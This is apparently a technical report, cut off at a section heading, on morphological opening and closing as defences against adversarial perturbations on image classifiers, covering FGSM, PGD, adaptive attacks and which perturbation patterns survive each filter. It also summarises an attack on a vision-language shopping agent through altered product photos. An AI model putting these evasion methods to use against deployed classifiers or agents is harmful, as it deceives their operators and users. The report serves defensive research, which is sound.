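# Morphological opening and closing as input filters against adversarial perturbations on image classifiers

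## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of filtering the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. One long-standing proposed defence is to filter every image before it reaches the classifier, and morphological opening and closing are candidate filters. Opening removes bright details too small to contain a chosen shape, and closing does the same to dark details. Both are standard image-processing tools that predate today's neural networks and need only minima and maxima over small neighbourhoods of pixels. How much they protect the classifier depends on what the attacker is allowed to change and what the attacker knows.

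### Images, classifiers and budgets

A greyscale image of h by w pixels is an array of hw numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales these numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function f that takes the array and returns a score for each class. It labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

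To train a classifier, its designers need a loss function L, a number that is low when the correct class y gets a high score and that rises as this score falls. Training pushes the loss down. An attacker pushes it up, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

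Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Without the constraint that δ belongs to S, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the new label would be correct. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of an adversarial example, which must change the classifier's label but not a human annotator's.

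Nobody can compute a human annotator's label inside an attack, so researchers substitute a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, measured by one of these norms:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one brightness level is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. A pixel at level 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and so may all its neighbours at the same time.
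- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4 costs √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L0 is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount. Turning twenty black pixels white costs 20. In colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values differs.

These norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every pixel by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 7.0, while flipping twenty pixels from black to white gives about 4.5. The twenty white specks are therefore the smaller change in L2, although they are easy to see and the shift is hard to notice. An L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes the specks, and an L0 budget of 20 excludes the shift. A perturbation is called dense if it changes nearly every pixel by at most ε, and sparse if it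 changes few pixels by any amount. This difference is likely to matter a good deal for a filter that deletes details according to their size.

None of these norms matches human perception well, and real attackers need not keep to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends their use on the grounds that a system that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer constraints, though a system that resists them may still fail in practice.

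### How an attacker finds a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a faint, dense perturbation can change a classifier's label, using a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. For the 50,176 pixels from before, with weights of magnitude 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by 15.7. With random signs, it would typically move by about 0.07. Most of the damage therefore depends on the pattern of signs, which gives some initial hope for filtering, since a filter might disrupt that pattern without removing the whole perturbation.

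Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues treated them as roughly linear close to a given image. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, meaning how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. It then takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

For each pixel that affects the loss, the attack changes the brightness by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this single step with ε = 0.25 made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

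The gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short ones:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back onto the budget. For L∞, this means returning any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
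5. Repeat from the second step, usually ten times or more.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel at level 100 whose gradient stays positive rises to 108 in four steps and stops there. If the gradient changes sign after two steps, the pixel moves from 104 back to 102. FGSM would move the pixel to 108 in both cases.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. To see how far it falls short, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. However, their networks had no input filter. A filter can make the gradient useless to PGD without making the system any safer. The standard attack in that case is BPDA, which uses the real filter in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward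 pass.

### A filter in front of the classifier

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) sorts most defences into training the classifier on adversarial examples, detecting and rejecting them, and purifying the input. Opening and closing would be purifiers. A fixed function g transforms every image x, attacked or not, before the classifier f labels it, so the system computes f(g(x)). *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana et al., 2017) is an early and influential account of this approach. The aim was for g to remove the perturbation, leave enough of the image to classify, and still work when the attacker has information about g. The paper tests five transformations, including JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels, but no morphological filter.

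Filtering the input is attractive largely for practical reasons. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, point out that an input transformation works with any classifier and requires no retraining. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) likewise attributes the low overhead of such methods to leaving the network unchanged. Some purifiers are slow, however. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, timed DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative diffusion model, at between 5.5 and 17 seconds per image, while their own small learned filters took 0.4 milliseconds. An opening with a 3×3 square takes the minimum of nine values around each pixel and then the maximum of nine, so its running time should be much closer to the second figure. Anyone can also work out on paper what an opening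 does to a given patch of pixels, which is hardly possible with a learned purifier, although the filtered image can be inspected in both cases.

The filter g also alters clean images, so evaluating the system requires two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. If a filtered classifier gets 700 of 1,000 untouched images right, and 300 right after PGD at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 70% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 30%. Robust accuracy can't be interpreted without the attack and budget. Even with them, it is only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may cause more errors.

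### What the attacker knows

A filter-unaware attacker computes the perturbation on f alone, and the perturbed image then passes through g. A black-box attacker can only submit images to the whole system and observe its outputs. Because those outputs include the filter's effect, a long enough black-box search tends to find perturbations that survive filtering, even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. A white-box adaptive attacker knows both f and g and designs the perturbation against the two together. The labels vary between papers. Guo and colleagues call the filter-unaware attacker "gray-box", while Räber and colleagues call it "black-box".

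Only the adaptive attacker can test a claim of security. The filter-unaware attacker maximises the loss of f(x + δ), but the outcome depends on the loss of f(g(x + δ)). An attacker who maximises the second loss over the same budget can always fall back on the unaware attacker's perturbation, and so can never do worse. Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering also holds that a system should stay safe when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this principle to adversarial defences and call resistance to an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". They add that a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The shape used in an opening would make a poor secret by that standard, because there are few sensible small shapes and an attacker could prepare for all of them. The attacker may not even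 need to know the exact filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that perturbations optimised against one purifier also defeated others in the same family.

The protection offered by JPEG compression, the most thoroughly attacked of the simple input filters, can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the filter. Guesmi and Shafique placed JPEG at quality 50 in front of a ResNet-v2 network and attacked it with a budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 44.97%, while robust accuracy was 41.27% under filter-unaware PGD and 0% under adaptive PGD. Some of their filter-unaware figures are hard to interpret (JPEG scores 62.43% under one L2 attack, well above its clean accuracy), so the adaptive result is more reliable. Räber and colleagues also found low robust accuracy when they adaptively attacked JPEG in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard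 set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255.

The same pattern appears outside plain classification. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model that picks one of five products on a rendered shop page. Attackers could change one product photo by up to 64/255, which is a visible amount. When the input was first compressed with JPEG, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers unaware of the defense and 8.3% against attackers who adapted to it. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals do not overlap.

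Some input defences keep part of their robustness under adaptive attacks. Räber and colleagues found that a learned compression model trained to output realistic images still had about 21% robust accuracy at 8/255, far more than JPEG. However, such a model can invent plausible detail, which a minimum or maximum over existing pixels cannot do. Researchers also still propose simple filters, now mostly in combination with other methods. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) combines random noise with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges. The bilateral filter was a poor defence by itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 1.0% at about 8/255 and lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.0%.

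### The question for opening and closing

Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, so there is little reason for optimism. But JPEG fails for reasons that may or may not apply to a filter that acts on the size and shape of details. It is better to ask which perturbations such a filter removes, and whether an attacker who knows the filter can still fool the classifier with perturbations that survive it. If the attacker can, the filter is of little use, even if it removes many other perturbations.

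Few researchers have put an opening or a closing in front of a classifier and attacked it, and fewer still have used adaptive attacks. This report therefore relies on three kinds of evidence. Derivations from the filters' definitions show exactly which pixel patterns survive, but not what label the classifier will then give. Tests of morphological filters measure the label directly, but only for the networks and attacks tested. Tests of related filters are more common, but they apply to opening and closing only as far as the filters behave alike. One related filter is the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The JPEG and bilateral results also come from related filters, though JPEG is less similar to opening and closing because it rounds frequency components and does not compare neighbouring pixels.

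## What erosion, dilation, opening and closing remove at each scale

An opening removes a bright detail, and a closing removes a dark one, exactly when the chosen shape, called the structuring element, does not fit inside the detail. Contrast makes no difference, so an opening removes a speck 200 levels brighter than its surroundings as completely as a speck one level brighter, whereas an averaging filter leaves more of the brighter speck behind. The rule for opening and closing follows from their definitions and holds for every image.

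### Black-and-white images

In a binary image every pixel is black or white, so the set X of white pixels describes the whole image. The structuring element B is a small set of offsets from a reference pixel. For a 3×3 square these are the nine offsets from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Write B_h for the copy of B whose reference pixel lies on pixel h. Then:

- Erosion, E(X), is the set of all h for which B_h lies entirely inside X.
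- Dilation, D(X), is the union of the copies B_h for all h in X.
- Opening is an erosion followed by a dilation: O(X) = D(E(X)).
- Closing is a dilation followed by an erosion: C(X) = E(D(X)).

The erosion marks each position where the element fits into the white area, and the dilation then draws a copy of the element at each mark. The opening is therefore the union of all copies of B that fit inside X (Goutsias and Heijmans, 2000, *Fundamenta Morphologicae Mathematicae*). A white pixel survives if at least one of the copies of B that cover it is all white. For a 3×3 square, nine copies cover each pixel. In a closing with a square, a line or a disc, a black pixel stays black if at least one all-black copy covers it.

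According to Serra's *Opening, Closing* (2000), Georges Matheron introduced this kind of opening in 1967, along with a method for sorting image details by size, as sieves sort gravel.

### Grey levels and colours

A grey-scale image x has a value x(p) at each pixel p. A minimum now replaces the test of fitting inside, and a maximum replaces the union:

E(x)(p) = minimum of x(p + b) over all b in B

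D(x)(p) = maximum of x(p − b) over all b in B

Opening and closing combine erosion and dilation in the same order as before. The opened value at p can also be computed directly, by taking the minimum of each copy of B that covers p and then the highest of these minima. The nine copies of a 3×3 square that cover p together span a 5×5 area, so each pixel of the opened image depends on 25 pixels of the original.

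The minus sign in the dilation reflects B about its reference pixel, which matters only if B is not symmetric about that pixel, as with a 2×2 square. The documentation of Kornia, an image-processing library for PyTorch, uses the formulas above and warns that OpenCV, another common library, leaves out the reflection. An erosion followed by an unreflected dilation with a 2×2 square returns the opened image shifted diagonally by one pixel. This shift could change a classifier's accuracy independently of any removal of detail, so tests with even-sized squares should check for it.

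Thresholding a grey-scale image at level t turns every pixel of at least t white and the rest black. Opening the image and then thresholding it gives the same result as thresholding it first and then opening the binary image. An opening of an 8-bit image is therefore equivalent to 255 binary openings, one for each level above zero. It also follows that only the ranking of the pixel values determines which details disappear. If a brightness curve stretches or compresses the levels but keeps them in the same order, the opening removes the same details.

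Colours have no natural ranking, and most software avoids the problem by filtering red, green and blue separately. Kornia applies one structuring element to every channel, and the manual page *Performs advanced morphological transformations* describes the same behaviour for OpenCV. *Shortest Length Total Orders Do Not Minimize Irregularity in Vector-Valued Mathematical Morphology* (2023) explains that taking minima and maxima separately in each channel can produce false colours, which do not occur in the original image. For example, an opening with a 3×3 square turns a single red pixel in a blue field black, because it deletes the bright speck in the red channel but keeps the dark speck in the blue channel. A closing alone would turn the pixel magenta, and an opening followed by a closing would turn it blue.

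The alternative is to rank all colours in one list, for example by red first, then green, then blue. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) notes that minima and maxima then always return colours from the original image. But a single list can separate similar colours and put very different ones side by side. In the red-first list, the pale cyan (100, 255, 255) ranks just below the dark red (101, 0, 0). Filtering each channel separately, as a grey-scale image, remains the usual choice.

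### A worked row

Take a structuring element of three pixels in a line, and suppose the row continues at level 10 on both sides.

| Image | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 10 50 10 10 10 60 60 60 10 10 4 10 10 |
| Erosion | 10 10 10 10 10 10 10 60 10 10 4 4 4 10 |
| Opening | 10 10 10 10 10 10 60 60 60 10 10 4 10 10 |
| Dilation | 10 50 50 50 10 60 60 60 60 60 10 10 10 10 |
| Closing | 10 10 50 10 10 10 60 60 60 10 10 10 10 10 |
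| Opening, then closing | 10 10 10 10 10 10 60 60 60 10 10 10 10 10 |

Three windows of length 3 cover the lone 50, and each also contains a 10. The highest of their minima is 10, so the opening lowers the 50 to 10. The three 60s fill one window, whose minimum is 60, so they keep their value. Every window over the dark 4 has a minimum of 4, so the opening leaves it unchanged. The closing takes the lowest of the maxima, which raises the 4 to 10 and leaves the 50 unchanged. A designer has to apply both filters to remove both specks.

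Erosion alone also removes the 50, but it narrows the run of 60s from three pixels to one and widens the dark speck from one pixel to three. In two dimensions, an erosion with a 3×3 square shrinks a white 10×10 block to 8×8 and turns one black pixel into nine. As an input filter, erosion would enlarge an attacker's isolated black pixels in the same way, and dilation would enlarge isolated white ones. Both would also move the edge of every object by a pixel.

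The dilation that completes an opening reverses these side effects. It widens the remaining 60 back to three pixels and narrows the dark run back to one. It cannot restore the 50, because the erosion removed it completely. *Binary Opening and Closing*, a textbook chapter, calls the opened image a much better replica of the original than the eroded image.

Opening restores the exact size of only those parts of an object that the structuring element fits inside. If a white tennis racket has a head 20 pixels wide and a handle two pixels wide, opening with a 3×3 square keeps the head and deletes most of the handle. Opening by reconstruction, a variant also available in Kornia, would restore the handle. It repeatedly dilates the eroded image without exceeding the original, so any shape that partly survives the erosion is fully restored. This is a weakness when filtering a classifier's inputs,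 because a thin bright perturbation that touches a large bright object would be restored too.

### Five properties

Write y ≤ x if image y is no brighter than image x at any pixel. With flat structuring elements like those above, which only select neighbours and add nothing to their values, opening and closing have these properties:

- They preserve order. If y ≤ x, then O(y) ≤ O(x) and C(y) ≤ C(x). Raising the three 60s to 80, for example, cannot make any pixel of the filtered row darker.
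- An opening never brightens a pixel, and a closing never darkens one: O(x) ≤ x ≤ C(x). In the worked row the opening changes only the 50, downwards, and the closing changes only the 4, upwards.
- They are idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing: O(O(x)) = O(x). Opening the opened row returns the same row.
- They are dual to each other. To close an image, one can invert it, open it and invert it back: C(x) = 255 − O(255 − x). Inversion turns the 4 into a 251 among 245s, the opening lowers it to 245, and the second inversion gives 10. If the element is asymmetric, one of the two filters needs a reflected copy.
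- They commute with an added constant: O(x + c) = O(x) + c. If every pixel of the row rises by 20, the opened row also rises by 20, with the lone speck at 30 and the run at 80.

Order preservation and the constant rule together limit how far an L∞ perturbation can grow inside the filter, which matters for dense attacks.

Serra gives a short proof of idempotence, which is less obvious than the other properties. An erosion followed by a dilation never brightens a pixel, so D(E(x)) ≤ x, and eroding both sides gives E(D(E(x))) ≤ E(x). A dilation followed by an erosion never darkens a pixel, and applying this to the image E(x) gives E(D(E(x))) ≥ E(x). So E(D(E(x))) = E(x), and dilating both sides gives O(O(x)) = O(x).

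Opening is idempotent, so running the same opening five times protects a classifier no better than running it once. Every opened image is a fixed point, an image the filter leaves unchanged. Serra shows that the opening of an image x is the brightest fixed point that is no brighter than x at any pixel. The filter leaves a fixed point unchanged even if an attacker made it. The open-close filter, an opening followed by a closing with the same element, is also idempotent, but it can brighten some pixels and darken others. Heijmans proves idempotence for a larger family of such combinations in *Easy Recipes for Morphological Filters*.

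At the edge of an image, these properties depend on how the software handles positions outside it. Kornia ignores those positions by default, so an opening remains idempotent and never brightens a pixel. According to its documentation, padding the image with a constant, reflected pixels or repeated edge pixels can break both properties. Padding with zeros can also darken the border. If the image ended at the last pixel of the worked row and the software added zeros beyond it, the opening would lower the final two 10s to 4.

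### Opening first or closing first

Girod (2013), in *Morphological Image Processing*, points out that each filter is biased when used alone: an opening removes only small white regions and a closing only small black ones. Combining them deals with both, but the order can matter. In the worked row it does not, because the 50 and the 4 are far apart. Consider instead this row:

10 10 50 10 50 10 10

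With the same three-pixel element, the open-close filter first deletes both isolated 50s, leaving a uniform row of 10s that the closing does not change. The close-open filter first raises the 10 between the two 50s to 50, because every three-pixel window containing it also contains a 50. This gives 10 10 50 50 50 10 10, which the opening leaves unchanged because the run of 50s is now as long as the element.

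The difference can be larger in two dimensions. One example is a white 5×5 square on black, with one black pixel at its centre, filtered with a 3×3 element. Every 3×3 window inside the square includes the black pixel, so an opening deletes all 24 white pixels and a closing afterwards restores none of them. If the closing comes first, it fills the centre and the whole square survives the opening. If black and white are exchanged, open-close preserves the square and close-open deletes it, so neither order is safer for every image. Heijmans shows that open-close-open never gives a brighter result than either order, and close-open-close never gives a darker one.

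This example also suggests starting with small elements, because a large element needs a large unbroken area, which a single speck can break up. Alternating sequential filters therefore apply openings and closings in turn, with elements of increasing size. Heijmans demonstrates them with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 squares on a 128×128 binary image in which random noise had altered about 15% of the pixels. Each larger square removes more of the picture as well as the noise. In *Tutorial and exercises*, a university exercise, students apply the same method to a noisy photograph after one opening and closing with a small diamond has left some of the noise. Heijmans also put a median filter before each opening and closing, and judged the results substantially better than the plain sequence's. These demonstrations used random noise rather than perturbations chosen by an attacker, and none included a measurement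 of a classifier's accuracy.

### Squares, lines and discs

An opening with a square element preserves an upright white bar on a black background if the bar is at least as wide and as high as the square. If the bar is too narrow in one direction, the opening removes it, however long it is in the other.

| Square | Widest bar removed at any length | Smallest block kept | Side as a share of a 28-pixel image | Of a 32-pixel image | Of a 224-pixel image |
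|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 3×3 | 2 pixels | 9 pixels | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| 5×5 | 4 pixels | 25 pixels | 17.9% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 7×7 | 6 pixels | 49 pixels | 25.0% | 21.9% | 3.1% |

An opening with a 3×3 square deletes a white line two pixels wide and 100 long on a black background, even though the line contains 200 pixels, but it preserves a white 3×3 block of nine pixels. The number of pixels in a detail is therefore a poor guide to whether it survives. A closing with the same square has the same effect on black details against white.

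A square structuring element removes diagonal strokes more readily than horizontal or vertical ones. For a 3×3 square to fit inside a stroke at 45°, the stroke must be five pixels wide along each row, or about 3.5 pixels wide measured perpendicular to its length. A horizontal or vertical stroke needs to be only three pixels wide. Rotating an object can therefore change whether its thin parts survive.

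A disc treats all directions alike but rounds off corners. *Binary Opening and Closing* shows this with a rectangle, which a small square aligned with it leaves intact. The chapter adds that using a square this way would usually be impractical, because someone would first have to turn a tilted rectangle upright. A small disc is also crude on a pixel grid. With a radius of 1, it is a plus sign of five pixels, which OpenCV's *Image Filtering* offers as a "cross" alongside rectangles, ellipses and diamonds.

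The plus sign also shows that a smaller element can remove more than a larger one. It has five pixels to the 3×3 square's nine, but opening a white 3×3 block with it cuts off the four corners, which the square would keep. An element is sure to remove at least as much as a smaller one only if copies of the smaller one can cover it exactly, without sticking out. Copies of a 3×3 square can cover a 5×5 square, and each larger square in the table likewise removes at least as much as the smaller ones. According to Goutsias and Heijmans, enlarged copies of a single shape in the continuous plane meet this condition exactly when the shape is convex, without dents or holes.

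Opening with a line removes different shapes than opening with a square or disc. An opening with a horizontal line of seven pixels keeps a horizontal stroke of that length even if it is only one pixel thick, but deletes vertical strokes up to six pixels thick. To keep long strokes in several directions, a designer can open the image once with a line in each direction and take the brightest result at every pixel. Serra proves that this combination is also an opening. On a retinal image, lines of size 10 in three directions worked better than a hexagon of size 10 for picking out aneurysms, which appear as small white spots, though Serra calls the result "far from being perfect". The lines probably helped by separating long, thin blood vessels from the compact spots.

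A filter with line-shaped structuring elements would preserve many of the thin strokes that a square one deletes, while still removing isolated pixels. But if the lines are seven pixels long, an attacker can add a bright seven-pixel line in one of the filter's directions, and it will pass through unchanged with an L0 norm of only 7.

### Measuring the detail at each size

A granulometry is a series of openings of growing size that measures how much brightness an image loses at each step. Let M_k be the sum of all pixel values after an opening of size k. Size 1 leaves the image unchanged, so M_1 is the original sum, and the share lost by size k is:

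F_k = 1 − M_k / M_1

Opening the 14-pixel worked row with lines of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives sums of 324, 284, 284 and 134. Length 2 lowers the lone 50 by 40 levels, about 12.3% of the total. Length 3 removes nothing more. Length 4 also removes the run of 60s, which brings the total loss to 58.6%. The differences between successive sums form the granulometric spectrum, which here has 40 levels of brightness in details one pixel wide, none in details two pixels wide, and 150 in details three pixels wide. A series of closings measures dark details in the same way.

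A designer could use such spectra to choose an element. If clean images have almost nothing at a width of one pixel and the expected perturbation has all its brightness at that width, a 2×2 square separates them well. If the two spectra overlap, every element either lets some of the perturbation through or removes part of the image. The spectrum measures brightness, though, and a faint outline may affect the classifier's output more than a bright patch of sky.

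The top-hat, x − O(x), shows the bright detail that the opening removed and where it was. For the worked row and a three-pixel element, it is 40 at the lone pixel of value 50 and zero everywhere else. The corresponding bottom-hat, C(x) − x, is 6 at the dark pixel of value 4. The top-hat values add up to the loss that the granulometry records for the same element.

Serra's results also imply that an attacker cannot change the opened image by brightening a pixel where the top-hat is already positive. The opening never lowers a pixel that sets the minimum of a copy of the element, so a pixel with a positive top-hat never sets the minimum, and brightening it leaves every minimum unchanged. If the 50 in the worked row becomes 250, the top-hat rises from 40 to 240 and the opened row stays the same.

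The top-hat of an attacked image contains the small bright parts of both the perturbation and the scene, without separating them. Top-hats of clean images are more informative for choosing a filter, because they contain only detail that the classifier would lose.

### Digits, small pictures and photographs

Handwritten digits are the images that an opening damages most easily. MNIST images have 28×28 pixels, with white strokes on black and most digits scaled to fit a 20×20 box. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) measured stroke thickness and found the original resolution generally too low for satisfactory morphological processing, so they enlarged each image fourfold before converting it to black and white, using a threshold chosen to keep thin or faint digits from vanishing. In one experiment, they took a mix of original, thinned and thickened digits, trained models only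 on those with strokes thinner than three pixels, and tested them on digits of every thickness. A 3×3 square is thus wider than the strokes of some digits, and an opening with a 5×5 square would probably erase much of the writing.

MNIST strokes have soft grey edges, so an opening often dims them before its structuring element is large enough to erase them. Suppose the values across a vertical stroke are 0, 100, 250, 250, 100, 0. A 2×2 square leaves them unchanged because the two columns of 250 are wide enough to hold it. With a 3×3 square, every position that covers the bright core also covers a pixel of 100 or less, so the stroke becomes 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 0. A 5×5 square erases it. A classifier trained on bright strokes might still classify the dimmed digit correctly, but this would need testing.

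Erosion can erase thin characters completely, so researchers who thin characters on purpose limit how much they erode. For *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro and colleagues set the size of each erosion in proportion to the digit's stroke thickness. *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) describes training images altered with ten structuring elements of up to 5×5 pixels. Dilations could use all ten, but erosions could use only the six smallest, "to avoid completely erasing thin characters". The same limit applies to openings, because the dilation cannot restore a character that the erosion has erased. An input filter with a fixed structuring element cannot adjust to the stroke thickness of each character.

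Broken strokes can also mislead a classifier, and an opening can break a stroke at its thinnest point. Castro and colleagues made a test set in which some digits had three narrow cuts, others had a local swelling, and the rest were unchanged. People could still read the altered digits easily, but accuracy on them fell by about 5.4 percentage points for a convolutional network and by 1.5 for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit by its resemblance to training examples. This is only indirect evidence about opening, because the cuts were not made by opening and the accuracy figures include the swollen digits.

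Closings can also damage digits, because they fill small dark details such as the hole in a small 6 or 8. A closing with a 5×5 square usually fills a hole that is less than five pixels wide in either direction. An open-close filter can therefore both thin out a digit's strokes and fill its loops.

CIFAR images are only 32×32 pixels and show whole animals and vehicles. The legs of a horse or the mast of a ship may be only one or two pixels wide. With a 3×3 square, opening removes such parts if they are brighter than the background, and closing removes them if they are darker. In a 224×224 photograph, the same object can be seven times as wide in pixels, so legs that were two pixels wide become 14 wide, and even a 7×7 square fits inside them. At this resolution, the filters remove finer details, such as whiskers, wires, the spokes of a distant bicycle, or the strokes of small lettering.

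A one-pixel speck stays one pixel at any resolution, while the object around it covers more pixels as resolution increases. In a high-resolution photograph, a 2×2 or 3×3 square can therefore delete isolated specks without changing the main shapes. This argument assumes that the attacker keeps to isolated specks and that the classifier relies mainly on the large shapes. The second assumption may not hold for a network that recognises a cat partly by the texture of its fur.

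No structuring element can separate an adversarial detail from a real one that looks the same, because the filter's output depends only on the pixel values. Suppose a ship has a white mast one pixel wide, and an attacker paints an identical white line beside it. An opening with a 3×3 square deletes both lines, and an opening with a vertical line shorter than the mast keeps both.

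## When the filters remove isolated bright and dark pixels

Opening and closing work best against sparse perturbations. An attacker who may change only a few pixels usually gains most by changing each one as far as possible. Xu, Evans and Qi compare the result in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) to salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered white and black pixels that image filters have long removed. The definitions of opening and closing determine exactly which of these pixels disappear from a flat background, but the published accuracy figures are for a related filter, the median.

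### The fit condition

On a uniform background, opening removes an added bright patch if and only if no copy of the structuring element fits inside it, however bright the patch is. Suppose the background has level b and an attacker raises a patch of pixels above b. Opening sets each pixel to the highest of the minima over the copies of the structuring element that cover it. If no copy fits inside the patch, every copy contains a background pixel, so every minimum is b and the whole opened image has level b. If a copy does fit, its minimum is above b, and the pixels it covers stay brighter than the background.

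An opening with a 3×3 square reduces a bright 3×3 block on a darker background to the value of the block's darkest pixel. If the background is 100, eight of the block's pixels are 255 and the ninth is 110, the whole block becomes 110. An attacker therefore has to raise all nine pixels to 255 for the block to stay at that brightness.

By the same argument with minima and maxima exchanged, a closing with a square removes an added dark patch from a flat background if and only if the square does not fit inside the patch. Since an opening never brightens a pixel and a closing never darkens one, a defender needs both filters to remove both kinds of speck. However, the opening in an open-close filter can join neighbouring dark specks into a patch that the closing does not remove, and an attacker could use a few such specks to delete real detail.

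Photographs are rarely flat, but a weaker form of the rule still holds. Suppose the pixels of a wall range from 96 to 104 and an attacker adds a white speck that the structuring element does not fit inside. Every copy of the element that covers the speck also covers a wall pixel, so the opened values lie between 96 and 104. The speck therefore changes the result by at most eight levels, however bright it is.

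The filters are weaker at the image border. With Kornia's default border handling, a 3×3 square centred on a corner pixel covers only four pixels of the image, so a white 2×2 cluster in the corner survives the opening. The same cluster would vanish anywhere in the interior. Along a side, a block of two by three pixels also survives.

### Specks, blocks and lines

A 3×3 median filter sorts the nine values in a pixel's window by brightness and replaces the pixel with the fifth. On a flat background, a pixel therefore comes out white wherever at least five of the nine are white. The table compares this rule with the fit condition for patterns away from the border. The results follow from the definitions of the two filters.

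| White pattern on a flat background | Pixels changed | After a 3×3 opening | After a 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | Nothing left | Nothing left |
| 2×2 cluster | 4 | Nothing left | Nothing left |
| Plus sign | 5 | Nothing left | 1 pixel left |
| 2×3 block | 6 | Nothing left | 2 pixels left |
| 3×3 block | 9 | Unchanged | 5 pixels left, as a plus sign |
| Horizontal line, 1 pixel wide and 50 long | 50 | Nothing left | Nothing left |
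| Horizontal line, 2 pixels wide and 50 long | 100 | Nothing left | 96 pixels left |

An attacker needs at least nine white pixels to get anything through the opening, but only five for the median. The opening also removes staircase diagonals, in which neighbouring pixels share a side, while the median keeps them because each window along the line contains five white pixels.

The median filter does less damage than the opening to thin parts of clean images, such as the two-pixel strokes of a digit, which the opening deletes. Repeated median filtering can also remove a 3×3 block. The first pass leaves a plus sign, the second leaves a single pixel and the third leaves nothing. Repeating the opening has no further effect because opening is idempotent.

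Both filters remove a white speck and a black speck that touch. The opening removes the white pixel, and the closing then fills the black one. If a white pixel lies between two black ones in a row, the opening turns it black, but the closing then fills the resulting run of three black pixels. The median works better where specks are crowded. If four white and four black pixels surround an untouched pixel, the median still returns the untouched value, whereas the opening turns that pixel black if the black specks are at the corners.

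### Edges and colours

An attacker needs fewer pixels next to a real edge, because the structuring element can fit partly inside the attacker's patch and partly inside a bright object. Suppose an object at level 200 has a straight vertical edge against a background at 50. The opening removes one or two white pixels placed against the edge. Three white pixels in a column survive, because they form a 3×3 block with two columns of the object. The opening lowers them from 255 to 200, so they look like a bump on the object. The median filter leaves even two bright, because they and three object pixels make up five of the nine pixels in its window.

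A single pixel changed by an attacker can also survive an opening if it fills in the missing corner pixel of a bright object, because a 3×3 square then fits into that corner. The changed pixel is no brighter than the object, so it may matter little to a classifier, but the fit condition for flat backgrounds does not exclude this case.

Software usually filters each colour channel separately, so the fit condition applies to each channel on its own. A speck present only in the red channel disappears from that channel, and on a flat background the other two don't change. Most strong colours, however, are bright in some channels and dark in others, so removing them takes both filters. For example, on a background of (120, 110, 100), an opening alone completely removes only white out of the eight colours that use only the values 0 and 255, and a closing alone completely removes only black.

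### Two ways to choose the pixels

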